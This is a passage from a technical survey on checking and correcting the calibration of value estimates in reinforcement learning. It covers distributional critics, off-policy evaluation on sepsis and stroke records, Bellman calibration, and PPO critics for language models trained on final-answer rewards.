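The same ideas apply to the many returns that are neither 0 nor 1, because calibration compares each group of similar predictions with its average outcome. Gneiting and Resin call this conditional calibration of the mean. Unconditional calibration requires only that the average difference between prediction and outcome be zero. The reliability diagram plots the average return in each group against the average Q-value. The mean squared error again splits into a calibration term and the variance of the returns within groups.

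Suppose a cloth-folding robot gets a single reward of 10 for a fully folded cloth or 2 for a partly folded one, with no discounting. In 100 separate episodes, its critic predicts a return of 5 at the start of each. If 40 cloths end up fully folded, 30 partly folded and 30 not folded at all, the returns average 4.6. The prediction is 0.4 higher than this average, but the standard error is about 0.45, so the difference isn't enough to show that the critic is miscalibrated.

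Calibration of the mean does not measure the spread of returns. A Q-value of 5 is correct both when the return is always 5 and when it is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Some networks therefore predict a distribution of returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, in which the network outputs a set of quantiles for each action. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return that 10% of episodes should fall below. The Q-value is the average of the quantiles.

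Quantile coverage tests such a network by measuring, at each level, how often the realised return falls below the predicted quantile. If this happens 25% of the time for the 10% quantile, very low returns are more common than predicted. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plot the observed frequency against the level and add up the squared gaps, but for predictions of the next state, not of returns. Another version of the test finds each return's position in its predicted distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and checks that the positions are evenly spread. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) shows that the two versions contain the same information.

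Overall coverage can be correct even when coverage is wrong in almost every state. For example, if returns fall below the predicted 10% quantile in 20% of episodes from half the states and in none from the other half, the overall rate is still 10%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) constructs a case in which correcting the overall coverage makes the errors within groups almost as large as possible. Grouping episodes by predicted quantile, as a reliability diagram groups them by Q-value, reveals some of these errors.

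Quantile calibration is a weak test when rewards are sparse. If 98% of episodes return 0 and 2% return 1, every quantile up to the 98% level is correctly 0, and no return ever falls below it. For the 10% quantile, for example, Gneiting and Resin's rule for such ties requires at least 10% of returns to be at or below it and at most 10% to be strictly below it. A network that outputs 0 for every quantile passes at nearly every level. Quantiles can also miss rare successes. With 51 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at the 99% level, so if the chance of success is 0.5%, all the correct quantiles are 0, and so is their average. For a single success reward, an ordinary reliability diagram of the predicted chance of success is more useful.

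### Tests of predicted return distributions

In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested whether predicted distributions reveal real differences in risk between actions. If action A always returns 0.5 and action B returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, their averages are the same, but a cautious user would choose A. Prasad measured such trade-offs as the average distance between the two actions' corresponding quantiles minus the difference between their means, which in this example is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The measure is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile.

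The 33 trained agents played small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, using QR-DQN or one of two other algorithms that predict return distributions. For each agent, Prasad restored 49 saved states and, from each state, ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions with the highest Q-values. In the states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the rollouts ruled out 40% to 95% of those trade-offs, depending on the game and algorithm. The correlation between predicted and measured trade-offs was close to zero, and the rollouts confirmed none of the predictions in the 1,617 tested states.

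The same test worked well where real risks existed. In a corridor with built-in gambles of known size, it confirmed 97% of QR-DQN's predictions, and the correlation was 0.92. But in Breakout, some of the largest predicted trade-offs were in states where the player had already lost the ball. All 2,000 rollouts from such a state gave the same return, but the network still predicted a wide range of returns.

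With only 200 rollouts per action, two samples from the same distribution differed by an average of 0.07 on Prasad's measure, and occasionally by more than 0.22. A pilot version with a fixed threshold of 0.05 therefore mistook noise for confirmation of two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs.

Acting on the predicted risks had mixed results. In the most strongly flagged Breakout states, QR-DQN identified the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for taking the action with the higher Q-value. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Prasad found no way to tell in advance which games' predictions to trust.

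The study compares the shapes of two distributions, so it doesn't show that the Q-values themselves were wrong. It also doesn't test sparse rewards, because these games award points often. An older comparison, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021), found a similar weakness in a small grid world with random transitions. It advises against learning quantiles directly if the aim is to manage risk.

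Prasad also tried recalibration, fitting a curve from predicted to measured trade-offs on some states and applying it to others. In the corridor, this corrected the sizes of the predictions and kept 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In the Atari-style games, it reduced false predictions only by shrinking all predictions so much that real trade-offs would not show up either. The recalibrated network passed the test there without making any distinctions, as a constant forecast can.

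The same kind of network could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly, so the network's design was not the cause. Prasad suspects the bootstrapped targets, which came from a policy that kept changing during training.

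## Checking and correcting Q-values from logged data alone

A hospital can't run rollouts to check Q-values, because it can't repeat an admission with a different drug and trying an untested policy on new patients would be unethical. It only has records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. Some robot and industrial projects have the same problem because trials are dangerous or slow. These cases require off-policy evaluation, which estimates a target policy's return from data that another policy collected.

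Logged returns can't simply replace rollouts, because they depend on the doctors' later decisions rather than the target policy's. If doctors save 80% of the patients who get a certain treatment and the target policy would save 90% of them, the correct Q-value is 0.9. Checking it against the records would make it seem ten points too high and would wrongly support a value of 0.8.

### Reweighting logged episodes

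The importance weights described earlier for multi-step targets can, in principle, let logged episodes replace rollouts. An episode's weight is the product of its per-step probability ratios, starting after the action being tested. The weighted returns have the right average if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy would take, and if the log includes everything that influenced both the behaviour policy's choices and the outcome.

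In long episodes, the product of the ratios can become very large or very small. If every logged action is 10% more likely under the target policy, the ratio is 1.1 per step and the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With a ratio of 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few episodes therefore dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted episodes would be as informative. If the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time and the target policy picks the first 90% of the time, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the average squared ratio is 1.64. After 20 steps, about 1.64²⁰, or 20,000, logged episodes are as informative as one rollout of the target policy.

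Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias. Doubly robust methods reduce it by using the weights only to correct a model's predictions. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that doubly robust estimates still depend on the effective sample size.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how little logged data can remain for evaluating a policy. They used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, an infection severe enough to damage organs. The learned policy chose doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours, and the only reward came at the end, positive for survival and negative for death. Because the policy always picked a single action, one disagreement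 with the doctors gave a patient a weight of zero. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients with non-zero weights.

Sparse rewards make this worse. If rewards came at every step, a patient whose treatment matched the policy for only the first few steps would still provide some information, but with a reward only at the end, the whole sequence has to match. The patients whose treatment does match can also be unrepresentative. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the patients who received neither treatment were less ill to begin with.

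### Training a second critic

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), one of the two methods in the earlier Humanoid comparison, avoids these products by training a new critic for the fixed target policy. Its targets contain no maximum, so it also avoids most maximisation bias. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) compared FQE estimates with those of the original critics on records of 44,894 stroke patients, with two treatment decisions per patient. Over about 450 training runs, the original critics' estimates of the policy's value were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates. Importance sampling did not help decide between them, because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Rhee considers FQE the least problematic method for these data, but nobody can confirm the level of its estimates without rollouts.

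FQE can also repeat the errors of the critic it checks. In the earlier example, every recorded robot gripped the cup by the handle, and the critic wrongly valued gripping the rim at 0.95. FQE trains a second network on the same log, which contains no outcomes for the rim. If that network extrapolates the way the critic did, it will also output 0.95, and the match will not be evidence that the value is correct.

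Both critics also depend on the same description of the state. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy after sorting patients' measurements into 100 clusters, then repeated this with four other random starts of the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. Evaluating a policy with the clusters that produced it would not reveal this disagreement.

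### Bellman calibration

In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lars van der Laan and Nathan Kallus propose a weaker test that needs only single logged steps. A value predictor v is Bellman calibrated if

v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

where the average is over the target policy's actions. Among all states with a predicted value of 0.30, for example, the one-step targets must average 0.30. Individual states in the group can still be wrong, as long as their errors cancel.

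A reliability diagram compares predictions with returns, whereas this condition compares them with targets that contain other predictions. Van der Laan and Kallus also define a strong version, in which the prediction for each group equals the group's average true value. They set it aside because testing it is generally at least as hard as learning the true values.

The log shows the behaviour policy's actions, so the targets need adjusting. For each transition, the method computes

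Y = Σ π(a|S) q(S, a) + w [R + γv(S′) − q(S, A)]

where the sum runs over all actions, q is a model of the one-step target and w is the probability ratio for the logged action A. Say the target policy chooses A 60% of the time and the behaviour policy 20%, so w is 3. The model predicts 0.5 for A and 0.2 for the only alternative, which averages 0.38 under the target policy. If A leads to no reward and a discounted next value of 0.6, then Y = 0.38 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.68. These adjusted targets have the right average within each group if either the ratios or the model is correct. Each contains only one ratio, so the weights do not grow with the length of the episode.

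Squaring Y − v would count the randomness of single transitions as error. The estimator instead averages the product

(Yᵢ − vᵢ)(mᵢ − vᵢ)

where mᵢ is the average target at that predicted value, estimated without transition i. The noise in the two factors is then unrelated, much as it was for the two independent rollouts in the earlier test. The average estimates the squared calibration error.

To connect this error with the true values, van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound:

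value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + lost information)

All three errors are root mean squares over the logged states. The lost information is the error that would remain after replacing each predicted value with the best possible number. If a critic outputs 0.5 both in states worth 0.9 and in states worth 0.1, no replacement can separate them, and the lost information is 0.4. C measures how far the target policy moves from the logged states. It is 1 if following the policy leaves their distribution unchanged, and large if the policy concentrates on states that are rare in the log.

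### Correcting the values

The same idea gives a way to correct a trained critic without retraining it:

1. Freeze the critic and set aside transitions it has not trained on.
2. Sort these transitions into bins by predicted value.
3. Compute their targets, using the current corrected values for the next states.
4. Set each bin's value to its average target.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle.

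This is the histogram version. About n^(1/3) bins is reasonable for n transitions, or ten bins for 1,000. The isotonic version chooses its bins by isotonic regression, the merging procedure described earlier for reliability diagrams. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend a hybrid that finds the bins once by isotonic regression and then keeps them fixed. In every version, states with equal predictions get equal corrected values, so the procedure can reduce the calibration error but cannot recover differences between states that the original predictions missed.

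In their simulations, isotonic correction cut the calibration error by 46% but the mean squared value error by only 8% when the critic had distorted the scale of the values. The value error fell more, by 37%, when the rewards had changed since training and the correction was fitted to 100 recent transitions. These simulated tasks give rewards at every step.

For Q-values, the method groups logged state-action pairs by their Q-value and averages the next state's Q-values over the target policy's actions. This removes the probability ratio, but the targets can then include Q-values for actions missing from the log. The method corrects these as if they were wrong by the same amount as equal Q-values for logged actions. For example, if gripping a rim is missing from the log and has a Q-value of 0.95, it gets the same correction as logged actions valued at 0.95.

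Van der Laan and Kallus tested this on data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 11 target policies and 20 random splits of the data. For critics trained for 1,000 updates, the hybrid reduced the Bellman calibration error by 23% and left the mean squared Bellman error of the Q-values almost unchanged. The histogram version reduced the calibration error by 14% but raised the mean squared Bellman error by 6%. Linear and purely isotonic corrections did not help these critics and sometimes made them worse. All the corrections improved critics trained for only 100 updates.

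Both measures compare Q-values with one-step targets, so they don't show whether the values moved closer to true returns. The researchers did check each policy's estimated overall return against known returns, and the hybrid reduced that error by only about 2%. Hopper is also not a sparse-reward task, since the standard version rewards the robot at every step for staying upright and moving forward.

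### Small residuals over a long horizon

Sparse rewards expose the test's main weakness, which is that constant errors nearly cancel, as they do in the plain Bellman residual. If a critic outputs 0.5 everywhere at γ = 0.99, and the log has no rewards or terminal states, the residual is only 0.005 per step. The value error is 0.5 if the target policy would also earn no reward.

The bound gives exactly this ratio. Relabelling every 0.5 as 0 would be perfectly accurate, so no information is lost, and C is 1 if the policy keeps to the logged distribution of states. The bound is therefore 0.005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.5, which equals the actual error, so the factor of 100 is not just the result of a loose proof. Correction works here, but each round lowers the value by only 1%, so it takes 390 rounds to bring it below 0.01.

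At γ = 0.99, a critic with a constant value of 0.5 would be Bellman calibrated if a reward of 1 arrived once every 200 steps on average. Ruling out that reward rate with 95% confidence takes about 600 independent transitions without a reward. Showing that the right constant is below 0.01 takes about 30,000 such transitions. At γ = 0.999, both sample sizes are ten times larger. At γ = 1, the residual in this example is zero, so the bound no longer applies.

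Terminal states give limited help because grouping by value averages their residuals with those of many other steps. If failed episodes last 1,000 steps and the critic outputs 0.5 throughout, the residual on the last step is 0.5, but the group's average is only about 0.0055.

Correction can make Q-values less accurate if the target policy would succeed but the log contains no successes. Suppose a robot's new policy would open a drawer 80% of the time, but no robot in the log ever opened it. Correction pushes every value towards 0 and the measured calibration error disappears, even though the correct value is about 0.8. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the log covers what the target policy would do, but a small calibration error is not evidence that this assumption holds.

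### Q-values as classifiers

Choosing between critics is easier than checking their level. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, considered tasks with γ = 1 and a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end. They call an action feasible if the best possible policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if no policy could. A good critic should give feasible actions higher values. If an episode has T steps, they prove that

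success rate ≥ 1 − T(ε + c)

where ε is the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and c is the largest chance that bad luck turns a feasible action into a hopeless state. With 15 steps, ε = 0.01 and no bad luck, the success rate is at least 85%. With 100 steps, the bound drops to zero.

A success in the log proves that all its actions were feasible. A failure labels none of them, because it may be due to bad luck or one wrong action among many good ones. The simpler of the paper's two scores, SoftOPC, works around the missing labels:

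SoftOPC = average Q over actions in successful episodes − average Q over all actions

Suppose 40% of equally long episodes succeed, and the average Q-value is 0.7 in successes and 0.4 in failures. The overall average is then 0.52, and the score is 0.7 − 0.52 = 0.18. The other score, OPC, counts how often Q exceeds a threshold chosen separately for each critic.

Irpan and colleagues calculated these scores for many trained critics and compared them with the true success rates of the resulting policies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in success rates that a straight-line fit to each score explains. The last column is for an older measure that sums Q − V along logged episodes.

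| Task | SoftOPC | OPC | TD error | Summed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ending at the first point | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Simulated grasping, training objects | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Simulated grasping, new objects | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Real grasping | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The real-robot result is the most impressive, although it rests on only 15 models, with success rates from 17% to 91%. Higher TD errors were associated with worse policies in simulation but better ones on the real robot. Randomness made the new scores less predictive. When Pong repeated the previous action 25% of the time, R² fell to 0.33 for OPC and 0.16 for SoftOPC.

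Neither score measures calibration, since adding 0.2 to every Q-value leaves both unchanged. SoftOPC can also favour overconfidence. An action that leads to success 1% of the time is feasible, so whenever it appears in a successful episode, a critic improves its SoftOPC score by valuing it at 1 instead of the correct 0.01.

### Q-values and deaths from sepsis

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to compare Q-values with real outcomes in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. They used a reward of +15 for survival, −15 for death and 0 at every other step. They learned Q-values for the doctors' policy, grouped the values from 3,580 test patients into bins and plotted mortality in each bin. Mortality generally fell as the Q-values rose, and they described the model as "well calibrated".

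These Q-values can be compared with recorded deaths because both reflect the doctors' policy. A falling curve is evidence that the Q-values distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but not that they are calibrated. Without discounting, a mortality rate of m gives an average return of 15(1 − 2m), so a Q-value of 9 should correspond to 20% mortality and a Q-value of 12 to 10%. A calibration test would compare the plot with that line, adjusted for discounting. Raghu and colleagues also converted the average return into a mortality of 13.9%, close to the actual 13.7%, but they read the conversion off the same plot. That plot already included the test patients' deaths, so the match was partly a result of the method.

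They then used the doctors' curve to estimate mortality under the learned policy. They estimated the policy's value with a doubly robust method, read the matching mortality off the curve, and concluded that the policy could reduce mortality by up to 3.6%. If the value estimate is too high, the estimated reduction in mortality will also be too large.

Gottesman and colleagues found such an excess in similar data. With rewards of ±100, γ = 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would have a value of about 100 × 0.95¹³ = 51. The doctors' policy, with 21% mortality, had a value of about 30. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was 70, which would require zero deaths and much shorter stays. Comparing an estimate with the highest plausible return in this way needs no rollouts.

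In a second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) warned that their value estimates might be unreliable and relied instead on plots of mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given. Among moderately ill patients, mortality was lowest where the two doses matched. Gottesman and colleagues, who included two of Raghu's co-authors, drew the same plots for a random policy and for one that never treats anyone, and both gave a similar U shape. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so the plot can make almost any policy look good.

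Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed the AI Clinician, an agent for treating sepsis, from intensive-care data. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned whether its strategies were optimal.

Later studies still convert values into outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* again derives a curve from the doctors' returns and applies it to the learned policy. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* reports a 95.83% survival rate for its sepsis policy, based on the records of 1,500 patients whom the policy never treated.

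### Medical dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) has the more modest goal of finding treatments to avoid. A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do. One network, D, learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and another, R, learns from a reward of +1 for survival. Both use γ = 1, so the correct values are probabilities, negated for D. −Q*_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that later treatment could achieve after treatment a in state s. In a dead-end it is 1 for every treatment.

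The trained networks don't give values that clear-cut. Fatemi and colleagues raise a red flag when the median value over the 25 possible treatments falls below −0.25 for D and 0.75 for R, thresholds they chose to limit both false alarms and missed deaths. Read as a probability, −0.25 means a 25% chance of death, which is far from certain. Their training batches included extra copies of the final steps before death, which can inflate the predicted risk, while the networks' overestimation of Q-values lowers it. The outputs therefore work better as risk scores than as probabilities.

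The red flags were associated with death. Among test patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Up to 48 hours before the end of the record, the method classified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in dead-ends, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If those rates apply to all 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors in the test set, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived, and the survivors' flagged states could not have been dead-ends because those patients recovered.

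The records can't show whether a flagged patient who died could have lived with other treatment. Fatemi and colleagues found that the treatments given had lower values than the best five of the 25 options, and suggest that better treatments were available. But the networks that flagged the patients also estimated the values of those five options, which the patients did not receive. The researchers acknowledge that their networks probably still extrapolate and that they did not test the method at another hospital.

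"Death" in these data also includes cases where patients asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support, so a network may learn to recognise decisions to end care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a "palliative confounder" in intensive-care data and reports that mean squared error, a standard measure, does not detect the resulting failure.

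### When the reward reflects how ill the patient was

Rhee's stroke study shows that even a statistically convincing FQE result can be misleading. The main reward was the patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Doctors choose treatments partly based on severity, so a high value estimate may reflect a patient's good prognosis rather than the benefit of a treatment.

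With a standard reward, FQE estimated that the learned policy improved on the doctors' by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the estimate to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcomes from information recorded before treatment and subtracted the predictions from the rewards, which reduced the estimated improvement to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). With disability after one year as the outcome, a similar adjustment reduced the estimated improvement from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

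The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, up to about 27% by Rhee's estimate, but that is too little to explain the drop. A critic could predict the original reward accurately for every patient the doctors treated and still be wrong about what would happen under a different treatment.

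## Value estimates in language models rewarded at the end of a response

Researchers can restart a language model from any point in its answer, so they can check its value estimates against real outcomes more easily than those of almost any other agent. In medicine, for example, doctors can't repeat a patient's admission.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the training considered here, the model gets a problem, usually in mathematics, and writes out its reasoning, sometimes over thousands of tokens. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. There is no reward before the end of the response, and γ is usually 1. The state is the prefix, which is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token.

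Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix, s′. For every token before the last, the action value is therefore

Q(s, a) = 0 + V(s′) = V(s′)

Q(s, a) and V(s′) are both the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from s′, the state after token a is added to s. The token's advantage is therefore V(s′) − V(s). If the model succeeds in 60% of attempts that start just before a token and 35% of those that start just after it, the token's advantage is −0.25. A network that estimates only state values can thus score every token in an answer.

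A value estimate is specific to one version of the model, its sampling settings and its length limit. The length limit matters because an answer cut off before its conclusion normally earns nothing. Some projects give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, in which case a value of 0 means a 50% chance of success.

### The critic in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, is a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the language model. The critic is a second network, often of similar size, with a single numerical output in place of word predictions. In each round of training:

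1. The model writes answers to a batch of problems.
2. The critic outputs a value for every prefix.
3. The algorithm combines these values with the final rewards to estimate each token's advantage.
4. It makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far one update can move the model.
5. It trains the critic on the outcomes, or on a mixture of outcomes and the critic's own estimates.

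Step 3 uses a weighted sum of TD errors:

advantage at t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the advantage estimate uses only the next change in value. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(sₜ).

*Start Classifying* (2026) points out that a critic whose estimates are too high distorts the advantages. If the critic outputs 0.8 where the model succeeds half the time, failures get an advantage of −0.8 and successes only +0.2, so the average is −0.3 instead of 0. In theory this doesn't bias the average update at λ = 1, because the error is the same whichever token the model picks next, but it adds noise. With a lower λ, errors in the critic's later estimates can also bias the update.

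### Testing critics with sampled completions

Researchers measure the value of a prefix by having the model complete it many times and calculating the fraction of completions that are correct. This is the rollout test described earlier, but it doesn't require a simulator. With 256 completions, the standard error is at most 0.031.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO's critic on competition mathematics against reference values estimated from 256 completions per reasoning step. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and its answers were at most 1,024 tokens long. The share of the critic's values within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65% during training. Errors grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and was less accurate on later steps, which vary more.

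They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

Yet the critic's explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Both results are possible because most steps hardly change the chance of success, so a critic can explain most of the variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Moghaddasi's firefighting critics similarly predicted returns well but not the credit for single actions.

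VinePPO replaces the critic's estimate at each step with the fraction of nine sampled completions that succeed. Its values were within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time. Most of these close estimates must come from prefixes that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. When the true value is 0.5, nine completions can't give an estimate within 0.05, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. But the estimates have no systematic error, and they picked the best of five steps far more reliably than the critic did.

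Sampling made each training step take about twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and 3 times as fast with the smaller one.

### Poor starting values and fading rewards

PPO failed more visibly when answers were longer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the model's answers became shorter soon after training began and its accuracy fell. They attribute this to two problems in the critic.

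One source of error is the critic's starting weights, which developers often copy from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. This network gives unfinished answers low scores, so the critic's values climb as the text gets longer. If they climb from 0.1 to 0.5 while the real chance of success stays at 50%, the TD errors along the way add up to 0.4, even though no token raised the chance of success. Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens got the most inflated advantages, and argue that this pushed the model towards short answers.

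The other cause is the common setting λ = 0.95. In the critic's training target, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, at a token 100 steps before the end. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own estimates. λ changes how much a single outcome can correct a wrong estimate but, unlike a discount factor, doesn't change the correct value.

For the first problem, Yuan and colleagues freeze the language model and train the critic on the outcomes of its answers before the main training starts. For the second, they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and keep a lower λ for the model's updates. *VAPO* (2025), a later system from the same company, ByteDance, adds a λ that rises with the length of the answer, along with several changes unrelated to the critic. Its developers removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics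 Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without the separate λ for the critic | 33% |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

These are exam scores, so they show that the critic's training matters but don't measure how accurate its values became. Too much pretraining may also hurt. Yuan and colleagues got better AIME results with 100 steps of pretraining than with 50 or 150.

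Early tokens still depend on the critic even when λ varies with length. *VAPO* sets λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length), which is 0.9975 for an 8,000-token answer. The final reward then has a weight above 0.006 only in about the last quarter of the answer, and its weight at the first token is roughly two billionths.

### Accurate at the start, flat along the way

Newer measurements suggest that critics can learn how hard a problem is but miss most of what happens during the answer. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of models that decide when to use tools, reports how well calibrated the critic's value estimate is at the start of an answer. Without a warm-up, the critic predicted about 0.5 for every question and had an ECE of 0.238. After a warm-up on selected data, the ECE fell to 0.043 for a 7B-parameter model and 0.059 for a 3B one. The critics also discriminated well, with ROC-AUCs of 93% and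 85%.

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic's values for prefixes in the middle of an answer with a much simpler estimate, the average success rate of 40 answers to the same problem. This average gives every token in an answer the same value. On about 5,000 prefixes from problems the critic had not trained on, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average. Most of the critic's values were also close to the average.

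Each reference value in this test came from only 20 completions. Where the true value is 0.5, even a perfect critic would appear to be off by about 0.09, so the scores understate the relative differences between methods. This noise can't explain why the critic barely beat the average, though, because another method scored 0.136 in the same test.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested only whether the critic's value moves in the right direction. They measured the chance of success at nine points in an answer by sampling 128 completions from each, then compared its changes between neighbouring points with those in the critic's value. PPO's critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one answer, when the model wrongly ruled out all but one solution to an equation, the measured chance of success fell by 0.99 while the critic's value rose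 by 0.04.

Accuracy is near 50% partly because many steps barely change the chance of success, so sampling noise determines the sign of the measured change. But in a separate comparison with a frozen language model, excluding changes smaller than their estimated noise raised the standard critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

A value can be correct even if it stays high after a mistake, because it predicts the final result and a model that usually notices its mistakes may still have a good chance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns against reading a critic's value as confidence in the current step. In its examples, the value did not drop at the step containing the error. The chance of success can also fall after a correct step. In an example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, two correct steps in adding fractions changed the measured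 chance by −0.3 and then +0.4.

### Why the values are flat

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* traces the flatness partly to the shared training target mentioned earlier. With R as that target, an answer's average squared error splits exactly into

(average value − R)² + variance of the values within the answer

so the second term penalises any change in value along the way.

The variance penalty alone doesn't make flat values the best solution. Suppose an answer starts with a 50% chance of success, which becomes either 90% or 10% halfway through. A critic that outputs 0.5 throughout has an average squared error of 0.25. A correct critic has a variance penalty of 0.04, but the squared error of its mean prediction over each answer averages only 0.13, for a total of 0.17. With enough data and a flexible network, the critic should learn the correct values.

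The paper's other explanation is that neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so they produce nearly the same internal features and updates to the network. Thousands of targets from one answer then act like a single target repeated many times, pulling all of that answer's values in the same direction.

The proposed remedy trains the critic only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus a point near the end of long answers. This reduced the squared error in the shape of the values by 36%, 11% and 21% at the 30%, 60% and 90% points, respectively. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

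Choosing three points at random gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Three random points in a long answer are usually far apart, so avoiding repetitive updates can't fully explain the improvement.

### Changing the critic's output

Wang and colleagues change how the critic represents a value. By Bayes' rule, a new token multiplies the odds of success by

(token's probability in successful answers) / (token's probability in failed answers)

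where both probabilities are for answers that continue from the same prefix. If a token is three times as likely in successes, a value of 0.50 rises to 0.75 and a value of 0.90 to 0.96. On a logarithmic scale, these factors add up. The TPPO critic therefore outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability.

With the same frozen language model, this raised the accuracy of the predicted direction of change from 50.7% to 52.7%. That gain is small compared with the improvement in the trained models, whose average mathematics scores were 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher than with PPO. The sign of the advantage from the new critic also matched the sign from the completions more often, by 15 to 20 points. Part of that increase may come from keeping values between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, an unnormalised advantage then always has the right sign, whereas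 an ordinary critic can output 1.1 for an answer that succeeds, which makes the advantage negative.

A larger network does not seem to help by itself. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. Their errors were similar at every size and varied a lot between training runs. The researchers' alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its errors fell as it grew, and it was better at picking the best of several possible next steps:

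| Number of candidate steps | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The standard critic does better here than in the 2024 test, but still picks the wrong step four times out of five when there are eight candidates.

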